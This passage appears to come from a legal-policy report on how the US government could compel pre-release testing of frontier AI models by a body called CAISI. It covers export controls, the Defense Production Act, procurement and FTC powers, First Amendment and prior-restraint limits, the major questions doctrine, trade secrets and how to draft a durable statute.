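Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence. The department often uses such letters to stop sales of chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a small group of countries that includes Russia and China. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

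The main legal difficulty is that someone who uses a chatbot never receives the model. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might control:

- **The weights.** These are the technology itself, so sending a copy abroad is the clearest case of an export. Showing the weights to a foreign employee in California can also count, under a rule on "deemed exports".
- **The outputs.** The rules cover information needed to develop other controlled items, such as certain hacking software. A model's answer might contain that information, but most answers don't.
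- **Access to the running model.** This is what Lutnick restricted, and it has the weakest legal support.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case against controlling access under existing export rules. The Commerce Department decided in 2016 that technology is not "released" just because someone could access it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

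The government's best reply is that access makes distillation possible. But programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct readable source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rule still excludes finished programs. Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible shortly after the order, while the later Harvard analysis called it novel and uncertain. The Harvard view seems stronger on access, but a court might defer to the government on national security.

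The department could send Meta the same letter about Muse Wonder Full. Meta has billions of users outside the United States, so it would probably have to withdraw the model as Anthropic did. The department could not use the letter to directly order Meta to hand the model to CAISI. Officials could make testing a condition of granting a licence, but they would first need a reason to think the model was dangerous. Without early access, they might not have that reason until after the release.

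Open weights are harder to control through export rules because the rules exclude published software. Before Meta publishes its weights, the Commerce Department could tell it not to send them abroad, which would include posting them for anyone to download. Meta would argue that the rules protect publication. The department has already made an exception that keeps files for making a gun by machine under the export rules even when they are posted online, and it could try to write a similar one for dangerous weights.

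The president can also use emergency powers to impose economic sanctions, which already restrict some cloud services for Russia. These powers are less suited to pre-release screening because Congress barred the president from using them against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

### Reports, contracts and consumer protection

The Defense Production Act lets the president direct industry, and collect information from it, to support national defence. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to require developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans, their protections for model weights and their safety test results. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

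A future president could revive the 2023 order and make Meta report its test results, but the order did not require developers to submit models for testing or delay releases. Meta could also argue that the Defense Production Act, a law about defence supplies, does not authorise general supervision of AI. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it every few years, so it would be a weak foundation for permanent screening.

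The government can set conditions for what it buys. Without a new law, it could write into its contracts that it will not buy any Meta model that CAISI has not tested. This could work well on a company that depends on federal customers, but Meta could afford to give up the contracts.

The government can also use purchasing rules to punish a company in ways that do far more harm than a lost sale. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models run autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued, calling the government's campaign against it illegal retaliation. A federal appeals court declined to pause the designation in April, although another judge had blocked a wider ban on government use of Anthropic's models, according to News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*. A rule that applied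 to every supplier would be much easier to defend in court than a designation imposed on one company during a dispute.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an FTC investigation into several leading AI companies, in which the agency can compel documents and testimony. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opposes new rules that would protect large firms from competition, but he says he will enforce existing law strictly. He is also vice-chair of a White House task force considering how to use current liability laws against AI companies.

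If Meta released a model after its own staff had rated the remaining risk high, the FTC could call the company's published safety policy deceptive. Proving unfairness is harder, because the agency must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The victim of the Muse Spark 1.1 breach was another company, which makes a test based on injury to consumers harder to meet.

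When the FTC finds a violation, it can impose many years of supervision. In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion and accept 20 years of outside privacy assessments. But the agency generally needs evidence of wrongdoing first, so it can't require every developer to submit its models before release.

None of these laws gives CAISI a general right to examine an unreleased Meta model. Together, they let the government collect reports, stop its own purchases, punish false promises and probably disrupt a closed model after its launch. Their coverage is weakest for open weights that have not yet been published.

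### Whether a model is speech

A new statute could give CAISI that right, but Meta would probably challenge it as a violation of free speech under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect the training algorithms that people write, but probably not the models' weights. They favour restrictions on dangerous AI, but advise lawmakers to draft them as if First Amendment protection will be strong.

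The main precedent for treating model weights as speech concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and needed a government licence to publish it. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that his source code was speech, because programmers read code to exchange ideas. The court did not extend this to object code, the version a machine runs. The decision is not binding, because the court agreed to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. Weights resemble object code in that nobody can learn what the developer thinks by reading billions of numbers.

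Meta could reply that researchers study and modify published weights, so releasing them is a way of sharing knowledge. It could also argue that a language model writes messages, whereas an encryption program scrambles them, so a rule that keeps a model off the market limits what its users can say and read. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, which suggests that readers have rights even when the source has none. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the court treated a social media company's choices about what to show its users as expressive, and Meta makes somewhat similar choices when it trains a model to answer in a particular way.

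These arguments are stronger for a model's answers than for its weights. Even if courts accepted some of them, a law could survive if it targeted what the software does. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban concerned the program's function. A test of whether a model can break into a computer also concerns function.

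### Prior restraint and the level of scrutiny

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before anyone can hear it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. To justify such a ban, the government would need to show something like "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The government could likewise end up dropping a case against an American model if a Chinese developer published an equally capable one.

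Licensing is a milder form of prior restraint, and courts sometimes allow it. Mark and Scher draw four conditions from cases on film censorship and permits for marches and other activities. The standards must be clear, the decision must come quickly, a court must be able to review it, and the government must justify a refusal. A permit system that doesn't depend on what people say needs fewer of these protections. Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably accept an AI model licensing law that met these conditions.

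Judges would also have to choose a level of scrutiny, which is how strong a justification they require from the government. A law that targets particular subjects faces strict scrutiny and must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial link to an important interest.

Under the First Amendment, courts could treat some parts of a screening law as neutral and others as restrictions on content. An NSA test of how well a model attacks a computer network looks neutral, but if the agency then told Meta to block answers about dangerous viruses, Meta could argue that the government had banned a subject. The government's best precedent would be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist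 organisations, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. By that reasoning, the government could restrict detailed help with biological weapons before anyone had used it.

*Holder* would help the government much less if an official objected to a model's politics or called it "too dangerous" without naming a danger. Mark and Scher also think some judges may find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract, though the incidents of 2026 give the government better evidence than it had when they wrote. The most defensible law would cover only serious cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and specific failures of control.

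A testing requirement is easier to defend in court than a government veto because Meta would still decide whether to release its model. If the law only required a copy of the model and a short wait, a judge would probably ask whether the wait was reasonable. Requiring public reports raises a separate legal problem, since in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled subjects such as hate speech. Requiring confidential reports on hacking tests would be safer because Meta would not have to take a public position on a controversial subject.

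### Why Congress has to be clear

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a broad reading of an old air pollution law. If the Commerce Department claimed that its export powers let it require its approval for every frontier model, Meta could argue that Congress never agreed to this, and Trump's order disclaiming a licensing power would help its case. The government would reply that Congress deliberately gave it wide discretion over threats to national security. That argument might save a narrow order about one model, but it is a poor defense of permanent licensing.

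The doctrine mainly prevents agencies from stretching old laws, so it is a reason for Congress to pass a new one, which would still have to be specific. Since 2024, courts have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so a judge could interpret a vague phrase like "frontier model" more narrowly than CAISI did. Mark and Scher also warn that normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Congress could set the first threshold in the statute and expressly let the department change it through a faster procedure.

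### Trade secrets

A mandatory review would show officials information Meta hides from competitors, such as training methods and the weights of closed models. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, noted that even the voluntary June order left confidentiality details for later negotiation.

The Constitution allows the government to require companies to submit trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide company objected to a law that let regulators use and disclose the data it had submitted. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, and that the government might owe compensation if regulators broke a promise to keep data confidential. But a company that submitted data knowing the law allowed disclosure had no such claim.

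A screening law should therefore keep the material confidential and specify who may see it. Federal employees can already go to prison for leaking trade secrets, and Congress should make sure the same penalty covers private testers. Congress could also let CAISI test closed models on Meta's premises. Meta would have little reason to object to sharing an open model's weights, which it was about to publish anyway, but its training data and methods could still be secret.

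### Drafting a duty that could survive

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has most of the features a judge would look for: numerical thresholds, written findings, expiry dates and court review. The SAFE AI Act's draft is more open to legal challenge because it would let the commerce secretary stop any model he considered too dangerous. Its promise of due process would help if the final text specified what that process involved.

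The clear subjects, firm deadline and rule on missed deadlines in Gottheimer's bill would help it in court. The NSA's open-ended recommendations would be hard to defend without a quick way to appeal them. A requirement to finish reviewing open weights before publication would also be vulnerable in court, since an understaffed agency could delay publication indefinitely. Congress could solve this by letting the NSA delay publication for no more than 60 days unless the government persuaded a judge that the model posed a specific danger.

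The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or company without a trial, and a statute that named Meta could count as one. A general rule would avoid that problem, and Anthropic would probably support one. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reports that, on the day the company lost Fable 5, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process".

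Congress could also put the duty to submit models and the power to delay their release in separate sections, and state that each remains valid without the other. If a court struck down the power to delay, Meta would still have to let CAISI test its models.
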